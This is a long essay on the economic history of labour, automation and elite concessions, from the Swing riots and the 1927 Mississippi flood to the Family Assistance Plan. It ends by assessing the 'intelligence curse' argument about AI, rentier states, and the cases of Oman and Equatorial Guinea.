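Food was so expensive in 1812 that it is hard to know how much of the violence was about machines. The evidence is better for the Swing riots, a wave of arson and machine-breaking by farm workers that began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties. Threshing, or beating grain loose from the husk with a flail, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of about five. Rioters attacked 514 of these machines in the second half of 1830.

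In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how far the machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the phrase "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, some for farms for sale or let and others from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines recorded in county farming surveys and compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

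Something else might have encouraged both machines and riots, or farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. To address both problems, Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects how many machines a parish had but should affect riots in no other way. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and Britain's heavy clay was hard to grow wheat on. Parishes on clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason that long predated the machines.

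A parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, the estimated effect of each machine is 0.218 ÷ 0.034, or about 6.4 riots. Adding regional controls raises the estimate to 6.6.

That figure is hard to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots and a straightforward comparison gives fewer than 0.4 extra riots per machine. Gaps in the records probably explain much of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one. If the records capture about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine falls to about 0.7 riots, which is still large. Heavy soil was unrelated to unrest before 1830, which supports the method, although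 wheat districts could have had some other grievance that year.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, where poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep. The soil test does not back up these correlations, but they make sense, since losing winter work is worse for people who have no other way to support themselves.

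Local and national authorities again disagreed. Some Norfolk magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates that a threshing machine deserved the same protection as any other property. Soldiers put down the riots and the courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. The riots also added to the pressure for electoral reform.

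### How long did wages lag?

Frey thinks the Luddites were right to fight back, because workers like them weren't going to benefit from the machines. Economic historians have long disagreed about when British workers in general began to benefit. Frey takes the pessimistic view that average real wages stagnated between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker grew by 46% and industrialists' rate of profit doubled.

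These figures follow the work of the economic historian Robert Allen, who named the period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who co-wrote the *Communist Manifesto*. Allen estimates that between 1780 and 1840 real wages rose by 12% while output per worker rose by 46%. If wages and output are measured in the same prices, the labour share must have fallen by nearly a quarter, since 1.12 ÷ 1.46 is about 0.77.

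Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had published a much more optimistic estimate in 1983, in which manual workers' real wages grew slowly until 1819 and then doubled by 1851. Charles Feinstein responded in 1998 with new series for earnings and prices, and also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. Feinstein found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's 2005 figures for building workers were more optimistic than Feinstein's, but Allen then largely defended Feinstein. Much of the disagreement is about what workers paid for things like rent, bread and clothing, and the records of those prices are patchy.

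So the lag lasted about 40 years on the optimistic view and about 70 on the pessimistic one. Even 40 years is most of a working life. Averages are also a poor guide to what happened to the people whose trade disappeared. O'Hare reports that 20 years after the attack on Rawfolds, no croppers were left in the Spen Valley, where the mill stood.

Machines were not necessarily the cause of the lag in wages. Britain was at war for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and its population grew by about three quarters between 1801 and 1841, which would have held wages down even without machines. FEPS also criticises Frey for treating technology as something that simply arrives. Some manufacturers sought inventions that let them replace skilled adults with children, who were cheaper and easier to control. On that view, the machines were partly a result of the struggle between employers and workers,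 as well as a cause of it.

### Planters who wanted their workers to stay

White cotton planters in the American South also wanted workers who were cheap and easy to control, but they already had them. By 1900 most Southern states had taken the vote away from Black citizens through poll taxes and literacy tests. Laws prohibited planters from hiring each other's workers and made it an offence to be jobless and homeless. Planters also offered their workers some protection from other white people's violence, which was valuable to people with few enforceable rights. Tractors were available well before the 1930s, but plantations hardly used them.

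*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) uses the Mississippi flood of 1927 to study what planters did when this labour left. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Red Cross camps took in 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in the three worst-hit states, but in practice local planters controlled the camps. Guards forced Black men to work on the levees or on planters' farms, and beat those they caught leaving. The Red Cross arranged for plantation owners to apply for the return of "their labor". After that, a planter's promise of protection was worth little, and many families moved to Chicago and other northern cities.

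The study follows 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. It compares counties in the same state by how much of their land the flood covered, adjusting for differences that existed before 1927. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by about 14% in a fully flooded county relative to a dry one, and it stayed lower for decades. The value of farm machinery showed no clear difference in 1930, but by 1940 it was 46% to 81% higher in the flooded counties, depending on which geographical differences the calculation adjusts for. Tractors were still rare, and flooded counties had only about one more for every 25 farms.

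The gap between the flooded counties and the others widened, which suggests that planters were not merely replacing equipment the flood had ruined. If they had been, the flooded counties should have jumped ahead and then lost their lead as equipment elsewhere wore out and was replaced. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties near other large Southern rivers that had not flooded, and found no similar change after 1927. The results for the 1950s and 1960s are less secure because much else was changing in the South by then.

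Mechanising does not seem to have made the planters richer, at least at first. If it had been a better way of farming that they had overlooked, land prices should have risen once the loss of their workers pushed them into it, but the study found no immediate rise. The planters' efforts to keep their workers were cruel, but they were probably right that keeping them was in their own interest.

### Getting rid of labour, or replacing labour that has gone

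Yorkshire mill owners bought shearing frames when croppers were plentiful, while Delta planters bought machinery after their workers had left. Both places eventually had more machines and fewer workers, so the motive can't be inferred from the outcome alone. One test is whether the owner would have bought the machine if the same workers had stayed on the same terms. Cartwright would have, but most planters apparently would not.

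The order of events and the change in wages are clues to whether machines pushed workers out or workers left first. Wages tend to fall when machines push people out, because the remaining workers compete for less work. When people leave first, employers have to pay more for those who remain, which makes the machines worth buying. Employers' behavior is another clue, since an employer who wants to be rid of workers has no reason to post guards to stop them leaving.

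Many cases are mixed. Historians still disagree about the mechanical cotton picker, which spread through the South after the Second World War. Some think it drove workers off the land, while others think planters bought it because workers were already leaving for better jobs. Both could be true, since planters had more reason to buy machines as workers left, and the machines then reduced the work for those who stayed. In a different case, the small cloth finishers of Yorkshire would have been content to keep their croppers, but they couldn't match the costs of the big mills.

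The difference affects how much leverage workers have. When families left the Delta, the planters lost money because they had no equally cheap way to replace them. Cartwright would have welcomed a cropper's threat to leave Rawfolds, because he wanted machines to do the croppers' work.

Yet being needed did not guarantee decent treatment. LeRoy Percy, one of the Delta's leading planters, opposed the Ku Klux Klan to protect his Black workers. After the flood his son Will ran the refugee camp at Greenville, where Black people had to work without pay and wear labourers' tags to get food.

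## What has made elites share power or income

Planters in the Mississippi Delta gave their workers very little even though they needed them, but other elites have made large concessions without any obvious sympathy for the poor. Parliaments full of landowners extended the British vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and by 1920 Britain's top marginal income tax rate was 60%. Scholars have explained such concessions by fear of revolt, the state's need for ordinary people's service, and divisions within the elite that made some of its members better off with reform. These causes often worked together, but they depend on different kinds of leverage, and automation would not weaken them all equally.

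### Votes instead of money

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that elites who feared unrest gave the poor the vote because promises of money often fail to calm them. Money would cost the elite less, but the poor expect the payments to end once they go home. The vote is much harder to take back, and it lets the poor set taxes themselves. Emperors who blocked industry had the same reason to distrust industrialists' promises.

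In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In most years the poor can't organise and the rich pay no tax. With probability q in any year, a slump or a lost war makes revolution possible. The rich can then either pay transfers while the danger lasts or extend the vote for good, and the poor then decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves the rich with nothing. Taxes have a ceiling, because above a certain rate people would shift into work that the state can't tax.

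Suppose income averages 100 per person, four people in five are poor, and each poor person earns 50. If the poor had the vote, they could set the highest workable tax, 40%, and share the proceeds equally, which would give each of them 70. A revolution that destroyed half the economy would give each of them 62.5 a year from then on. The poor would therefore not revolt if they had the vote, but would if the rich offered nothing. Suppose also that the poor value next year's income at nine tenths of this year's. If the threat of revolution recurs one year in ten, paying the full 40% only in those years is worth the same to the poor as a steady income of about 54. That is less than 62.5, so the rich extend the vote to prevent a revolution. If the threat recurs six years in ten, the same policy is worth nearly 63, so the rich can prevent a revolution this way and keep power.

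A frequent threat thus helps the elite keep its monopoly on power, while a rare one ends it. The result is less clear when the threat is neither frequent nor rare. With these numbers, once the danger recurs more than about one year in eight, the poor would accept a single payment if they expected to get the vote at the next crisis, and the rich would then be tempted to wait. The published result doesn't allow for this, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have since posted a correction to the paper.

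Acemoglu and Robinson use the argument to explain Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late 19th century. Bismarck's government introduced a welfare state but did not let parliament control ministers, and Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after military defeat. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended effective voting rights earlier.

British reformers were open about their motives. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Between 1859 and 1865, when the country was calm, leaders of both main parties colluded to keep reform out of Parliament. After a slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

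Later events fit the theory less closely. Taxes rose from 8.1% of national product in 1867 to 18.8% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. But pensions and unemployment insurance came only between 1906 and 1914, about 40 years after the second Reform Act. By Acemoglu and Robinson's own figures, income inequality had already fallen steeply between 1871 and 1901, so rising skills and schooling probably did more than transfers to reduce it.

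The 1832 act is also hard to explain with the model. It raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and gave nothing to farm labourers. In the model, extending the vote to a small minority doesn't work as a commitment, because the new voters can't outvote the rich. If fear produced the act, the act probably worked by giving middling property owners a reason to side with the aristocracy against the poor.

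### The election of 1831

Politicians may talk about revolution to win support for something they already want. Aidt and Franck therefore looked for evidence that fear changed behaviour, and found it in the effects of the Swing riots (*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, 2015).

The House of Commons approved Grey's bill on 22 March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Grey needed a larger majority and asked the King for an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill and nearly all Tories opposed it, so the party of a constituency's MPs is a fair guide to whether its voters, or the landowners who controlled them, wanted reform. Most of the riots had occurred since the previous election in the summer of 1830. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, many of which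 were small market towns surrounded by farmland.

Aidt and Franck compared constituencies with similar past support for the Whigs and found that each additional riot nearby raised the Whig share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. Overall, the Whig share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at that rate accounts for about a third of the rise, though Aidt and Franck put it at about half. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference. The riots also did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which suggests that they had not simply broken out in places that were already turning Whig.

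The riots had spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's travelling time from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots it would have. This method gives an effect of 2.53 points per riot, or 24 points in the average constituency, which is more than the whole swing to the Whigs. Either the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots, or distance from Sevenoaks also affected Whig support in some other way, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

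Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform influenced how MPs voted in March, while urban violence had some effect and rural violence had none. Some MPs also had a selfish reason to vote for the bill, because their counties would gain seats. The two studies are compatible if voters who lived near the fires were more frightened than MPs who had won their seats before most of the riots. The Whig leaders had already wanted a limited reform for years, partly because they expected the new voters to support them, and fear helped to give them the majority they lacked.

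Evidence from other countries supports this. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of voting rights across the world, links revolutionary threats to giving poorer classes the vote, and electoral calculation to giving it to women. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats led to pre-emptive reforms in 19th-century Europe and in Africa.

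### Conscripts and taxes

In the two world wars, governments depended on people without property to serve in their armies. In *Taxing the Rich*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that this dependence changed taxation by changing what people thought was fair. In their view, people support heavy taxes on the rich when they believe that the state has favoured the rich in some other way and that the tax would make up for it. During the First World War, governments conscripted men but not capital, and factory owners made high profits from war orders. Campaigners in Britain, Canada and the United States demanded the "conscription of wealth", and opponents complained about the phrase's appeal.

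Before the First World War, the British government was planning a small cut in income tax. Instead, the top rate rose from 8.33% in 1914 to 60% in 1920, while the American top rate rose from 7% to 77%, according to Bell's *A history of taxing the rich* (2016). In the Second World War, top rates passed 90% in some countries, Scheve said in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*.

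A top rate can mislead if few people pay it, so the share of income that British households paid in all taxes is more informative. Scheve and Stasavage (2015), in a presentation also called *Taxing the Rich*, give these figures, which two economists compiled in 1943:

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
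| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

In 1913 the very rich paid only a slightly larger share of their income in tax than the poor. By 1918 they paid about five times as large a share, and they still did in 1937.

The timing of Canada's income tax suggests that conscription mattered as well as the cost of the war. In April 1917, nearly three years into the fighting, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July. Across 20 countries since 1800, Scheve and Stasavage find that mass mobilisation raised the top income tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. They find no rise after countries gave all men the vote.

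Scheve and Stasavage's finding is a problem for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which poor voters demand as much redistribution as they can get. The two pairs disagree partly because they measure different things, since a government can spend far more on schools and pensions without a high top rate of income tax. Votes may also have mattered once war had given people an argument for taxing the rich. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's calculations, mobilisation for war raised the top rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by almost nothing elsewhere, though another calculation shows a much smaller difference between the two groups.

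In *Taxation as Compensation*, the legal scholar Daniel Hemel suspects that talk of fairness hid a bargain over taxing the rich. Governments needed young men to fight, and most of them were poor or middle class, so those classes could demand more in return. Hemel adds that fairness to soldiers would justify taxing everyone who stayed at home, not only the rich. But neither fairness nor bargaining easily explains why the taxes lasted. The top American income tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam.

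*The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) offers a way to separate fairness from the need to repay war debts, because the debt was national but some places lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev located the homes of 839,626 British war dead and calculated the death rate among conscripts in 509 constituencies. In elections from 1918 to 1935, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote for each additional percentage point in the death rate. MPs from the worst-hit places were also more likely to support progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that governments also needed the money. The results count somewhat against Hemel's suspicion too, because these voters had already given their military service and were no longer bargaining over it, but could still use their votes to ask for something in return.

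Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Scheve and Stasavage think that these tax increases depended on the military technology of the time. Railways let governments move and supply armies of millions, but precision weapons and drones have since made such armies less useful. Scheve and Stasavage therefore doubt that the tax rates of the mid-20th century will return.

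### Reformers with something to gain

An elite might also share power without outside pressure. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with jobs and favours, and that this may leave most of the elite worse off.

Suppose that 100 people have the vote and the government has £10,000 to spend. A politician can win by giving 51 of them favours worth £196 each. The same money would build a sewer worth £150 to every voter, but the 51 prefer their £196, so the government never builds it. A voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the 51 can expect only £100 on average, so he would be better off with the sewer. If 1,000 people had the vote, the £10,000 would provide favours worth only about £20 to each of the 501 people in a bare majority, and a politician who promised the sewer would win easily. The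 original voters therefore gain by giving 900 others the vote, even if the newcomers pose no threat of unrest. The exceptions are those who could count on being among the 51.

Lizzeri and Persico find this consistent with public spending and party politics in 19th-century Britain. Parliament reformed town government in 1835, three years after the first Reform Act, and William Gladstone's government opened the civil service to competitive examination soon after the second. Growing towns needed water and drains, which richer residents wanted as much as anyone. But this need grew steadily, while franchise reform came in bursts that usually followed unrest. The argument better explains why many members of the elite could tolerate reform than why they accepted it in 1832 or 1867.

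Party rivalry is another possible motive. In 1866 the Conservatives helped to defeat a Liberal reform bill, and the next year their leader in the Commons, Benjamin Disraeli, carried a more radical one. If Disraeli hoped to win over the new voters, he failed, because the Conservatives lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson note that the act also raised the number of voters by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the Conservatives' rural strongholds. They think both parties had concluded that reform was coming and wanted to set its terms. Disraeli did limit the transfer of seats from the countryside to the towns. This evidence suggests that outside pressure mattered more than competition within the elite in deciding when reform came, but less in deciding its details.

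### The American automation debate

In the 1960s the United States considered a concession to people whom machines might make unnecessary. In March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the socialist writer Michael Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", which meant combining computers with self-regulating machines.

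They expected cybernation to make almost unlimited production possible with less and less labour. But most people needed a job to buy goods, so an economy that needed fewer workers would also have fewer customers, and poverty would persist while factories sat idle. They asked the government to guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right" and to spend heavily on schools, housing and public works during the transition, and received a courteous reply from a White House aide.

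Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its 14 members included the chairman of IBM, the leader of the car workers' union and the economist Robert Solow. In their report of February 1966, *Technology and the American Economy*, they rejected the forecast. Output per hour had grown by about 2% a year before the Second World War and by about 3.2% a year since 1947, which was faster but far from revolutionary. They blamed the high unemployment of recent years on too little spending in the economy as a whole. Technology, they said, helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but not how many. They seemed to be right, as unemployment had fallen from more than 5% in early 1964 to about 4%.

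The commission nevertheless recommended part of the same remedy. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs. It also proposed a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the tax office would pay people whose income fell below a set level. It reasoned that some families would be poor even in a healthy economy, so its case did not depend on machines abolishing work.

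The idea came closest to becoming law under Richard Nixon, a Republican. In August 1969 he proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four with no other income. A family could have earned $720 a year without losing any benefit, and would then have lost 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. A family of four earning $2,000 would have received $960, and payments would have stopped at earnings of $3,920. The plan covered only families with children, including those with a parent working full time for low pay. Adults who could work, other than mothers of young children, would have had to accept a job or training or lose their part of the benefit. Nixon denied that the plan was a guaranteed income.

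The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155. The Senate Finance Committee rejected it in November. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but the Senate dropped its family provisions in 1972.

### Why the proposals appeared, and why they failed

Fear of revolt fits the timing of Nixon's plan. Riots had broken out in Los Angeles in 1965, in Newark and Detroit in 1967, and in many more cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that American governments expand relief when the poor are disorderly and cut it back when order returns. Fear of revolt explains the earlier proposals less well, because *The Triple Revolution* came before the worst riots and the commission reasoned mainly about demand and productivity.

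Much of the support for an income guarantee came from within the elite. These supporters disagreed about the poor, but for a time they had different reasons to support the same bill. Milton Friedman, on the right, proposed a negative income tax in 1962 as a simpler replacement for existing welfare programmes, while James Tobin, on the left, supported one as a more generous addition to them. More than 1,000 economists petitioned for some form of guaranteed income in 1968. State governors faced rising welfare bills and wanted the federal government to pay more of them. The National Association of Manufacturers supported Nixon's plan, though the Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

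The government's need for people explains almost nothing about the proposals, and *The Triple Revolution* started from the premise that the economy would need people less. Employers' need for workers does help to explain why the plan failed. The state with the lowest welfare payments gave a family of four about $39 a month, or $468 a year, so the plan's $1,600 a year would have transformed the position of poor families in the rural South. Southern politicians saw that this could reduce the supply of cheap labour. Phil Landrum, a congressman from Georgia, complained that nobody would be left to push wheelbarrows or press shirts. Russell Long of Louisiana chaired the Senate committee that rejected the plan. Low benefits let planters keep their workers without the guards that Delta planters had used in 1927.

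The laws Congress passed instead support this explanation. The 1972 law that dropped the family plan created a guaranteed income only for people who were old, blind or disabled, from whom employers expected little work. In 1975 Congress added a tax credit for poor parents, which Long had championed, and paid it only to those with earnings. Labour supply was not the only consideration, since many Americans also thought that people who couldn't work deserved help more than those who could. That belief could also explain both laws.

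Division did at least as much damage. Liberals disliked the work requirement and thought $1,600 was far too little. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, demanded $5,500 and campaigned against the bill. Some liberal Democrats on the committee voted with the conservatives. Republican critics showed that some families would lose more in medical and housing benefits than they gained by earning more. Nixon's own commitment also faded, and by July 1970, according to the published diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, he wanted the Democrats to kill the plan while he appeared to fight for it.

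By then the wave of riots had ended. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that elites will withdraw an offer made under threat of unrest once the threat passes, unless the poor have the votes to enforce it. Poor Americans could vote, including Black southerners, whose voting rights Congress had begun to enforce in 1965. But only about one American in eight was poor, whereas in the model the poor are a majority. A vote protects a group's income only if the group can win elections or find allies, and the supporters of the Family Assistance Plan could not keep their coalition together. Technology that took work from most voters would create a much larger group with an interest in such a plan.

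### Which causes depend on being needed

Of the three causes, the state's need for service depends by definition on human labour. A government that fights with machines has no conscripts to compensate, and a population that has not gone to war can't ask for repayment as bereaved British voters did. People could still argue that the state had favoured the owners of the machines, and Scheve and Stasavage allow that a large economic shock might make this argument persuasive. But people would lack the leverage they have when an army needs recruits.

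Elites can fear a revolt by people whose labour they don't need. The Swing rioters frightened voters even though farmers needed less of their labour than before, because a riot can work where a strike would be useless. But the fear depends on whether the government can put the revolt down, and governments have always needed other people to do that for them. In November 1918 German sailors and soldiers mutinied, and the old regime fell within days. If machines did the work of soldiers and police, elites could have much less reason to fear unemployed people, even if those people were just as angry.

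Of the reasons elites have shared power or income, divisions within the elite depend least on ordinary people being useful. In Lizzeri and Persico's argument, new voters don't have to work, fight or threaten anyone. There only have to be enough of them to make patronage a poor way of winning elections. The same could be true in a country that lived on the output of machines, and some oil states have built welfare systems although they depend little on their citizens' labour. But when reform comes this way, members of the elite choose whom to admit and on what terms, and outsiders have little say if those members settle their differences.

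## Whether rulers would provide for people whose work they do not need

Oil gives some governments a large income that owes little to their people's work. A few of them have built generous welfare systems, while others have left most of the population in poverty. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that advanced AI would put almost every government and large company in the position of an oil state, and that neglect would be the default. With the steps numbered, their argument is:

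1. Powerful actors, such as states and large companies, invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring them money, through taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolt.
2. Once AI does nearly all the work, powerful actors will get their income from AI, so spending on people's education, wages or health will no longer bring a return.
3. AI policing and autonomous weapons will let states detect and defeat most revolts, so rulers will have less to fear.
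4. Powerful actors will therefore invest much less in people, unless something changes their incentives.

Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They think people can still prevent it, and they mostly propose technologies and institutions that would keep ordinary people economically and politically relevant.

The argument is much stronger for dictatorships than for democracies. Votes are one reason rulers invest in people, and neither AI income nor AI policing abolishes elections. Drago and Laine partly accept this, since they expect autocracies with labour-replacing AI to succumb to the curse and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping it. To apply the argument to democracies, they also need to show that votes would stop protecting people.

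### What people are worth to states and companies

There is plenty of evidence that the powerful invest in people for a return. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because rivals were competing to hire them. States built schools, roads and reliable courts partly because educated people with secure property pay more tax. But a return is probably not their only motive. Ministers and company founders have beliefs and loyalties as well as interests, though Drago and Laine write that powerful actors don't care about people "out of the goodness of their heart".

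Drago and Laine reply, in a later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a while, but that incentives have the most influence in the long run. One of their examples comes from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues on how competition between states shapes societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. The example makes it plausible that a technology can change whom rulers need, but it isn't evidence of how quickly AI would do so. If a welfare state outlasted its economic purpose by 80 years, Drago and Laine would still be right about the long run, but it would have protected nearly everyone alive today for the rest of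 their lives.

Governments currently depend on people's work for much of their income. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes provided only 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country in 2022. They suggest watching for a shift towards the pattern in Norway, where oil provides about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75%. Such a shift would show how far a government had stopped relying on people's work, but not whether it was neglecting them, since Norway looks after its people very well.

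The change could also cause a budget crisis before it made any government independent of its people. Suppose a state raises 46% of its revenue from employment and 11.5% from companies. If employment taxes disappeared, it would have to collect five times as much from companies to keep its revenue the same, while many more people needed support. Companies could also move abroad to avoid the higher taxes. Dorrell adds that a government that relied for revenue on the profits of a few technology firms instead of on workers might start to respond mainly to those firms.

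Some economists expect people to keep certain jobs because customers prefer a human. Most parents, for example, would probably rather have a human teach their children. The Intelligence Curse makes the good point that a preference creates a job only if someone pays for it. A government that gained nothing from educated citizens would have less reason to fund schools, and parents without an income couldn't pay the teachers themselves.

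### How far AI resembles oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a ruler with resource income doesn't need a productive population to tax. Another is that rulers fear educated opponents, and this fear weighs more when they don't need educated workers.

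Researchers are less sure of the resource curse than Drago and Laine suggest. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, note that most statistical studies link resource income to worse health and schooling, but that many of these studies compare countries with the same income per head. This biases the results against oil states, because oil raises average income long before a country has the schools and hospitals usual at that level. A fairer comparison would be with the same country without its oil, which would probably be poorer. A few studies that try to avoid this bias find that resources improve health and education. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of minerals and extreme poverty, is also weaker than it looks, because those minerals are still in the ground and the country has been through terrible wars.

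Even if oil is a curse, AI differs from it in several ways. Oil runs out, so a far-sighted ruler has some reason to prepare people for other work. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries and has begun to reform its treatment of women. AI would not run out, and it would probably keep improving.

Oil states also need foreign buyers. A ruler can neglect people at home and still sell oil because people in other countries earn enough to drive cars. If AI replaced workers everywhere, there would be no prosperous workforce abroad to sell to. Drago and Laine answer that states and companies could produce for themselves and each other. They would still want land, energy, computer chips and military power, and a rich owner might want to colonise Mars. Firms that sold to the general public would shrink, but others could do well. Losing foreign customers might therefore not force anyone to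 look after people at home. It would also remove a source of outside pressure, since buyers can threaten to stop buying.

The most important difference is that an oil state still needs people to run it. It may need few workers at the wells, but it needs tax officials, police officers and soldiers, who can demand something in return. AGI could do their jobs too. In all these respects, AI would make rulers less dependent on their people than oil does.

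Other differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. In most oil states the government owns the oil or controls access to it, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. To raise money from AI, a government would have to tax those companies, and it might want the public's support in a dispute with them. Oil money has also often gone to governments that already answered to very few people, while several of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are established democracies.

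### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil alone can't explain how a state treats its people, because oil states treat theirs so differently. Eibl and Hertog begin with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most of the oil money went to the president's small circle.

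These figures make the two countries look more similar than they were. Equatorial Guinea only began to earn large sums from oil in the 1990s, so Oman had about 25 years longer to spend its money on hospitals. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Oman's government had oil money for several years before spending much of it on its people.

Oman discovered oil in the mid-1960s, when it had almost no infrastructure and most people couldn't read. Its ruler, Sultan Said, was obsessed with avoiding debt and refused to share the new wealth. He also thought education was dangerous, and told British diplomats they had lost India because "you educated the people". His 1968 budget allocated 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

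By then he was fighting a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar. The rebels' main complaint was that Oman remained poor while its oil income grew and its neighbours prospered. In 1968 they adopted Marxism and announced that they would liberate the whole country. By 1970 a second group was raiding towns outside Dhofar, and British diplomats feared that the government would fall. In July the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

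Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics within days. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971 and rose by another 70% in 1972. The country had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos continued to spend heavily on the army, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

Eibl and Hertog conclude that Qaboos was generous because of the rebellion, and that oil revenue made this possible. An oil ruler with no serious opponents gains little from building hospitals. But if an organised movement threatens to take over the government, the ruler has a reason to win back the people who might support it. The ruler could rely on force alone, though soldiers may change sides and the fighting may spread. A poor government often has to choose between paying soldiers and paying teachers, whereas an oil state can afford both. Public services are unlikely to win over separatists,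 because they want their own country.

To test this beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog used a database that rates how serious a threat movements against the political system posed in each country and year. For each threatened country, they constructed a comparison from unthreatened countries whose schooling or health had previously followed a similar path. They then measured the average gap between the two over the next 15 years. The results for secondary school enrolment were:

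| Type of country | Aim of the movement | Threatened countries | Effect on enrolment, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich | Take over the government | 9 | +15.0 |
| Oil-rich | Break away | 4 | +0.4 |
| Oil-poor | Take over the government | 13 | −0.5 |
| Oil-poor | Break away | 6 | −5.5 |

Access to health care followed a similar pattern. Access to basic education fits the theory less well, because it also became more equal in oil-rich states facing separatists, and by a larger amount. Each group contains so few countries that one or two unusual cases could make a large difference. The main result also seems to come from left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution. Eibl and Hertog found no such effect for religious or fascist movements, though they had too few cases to be sure.

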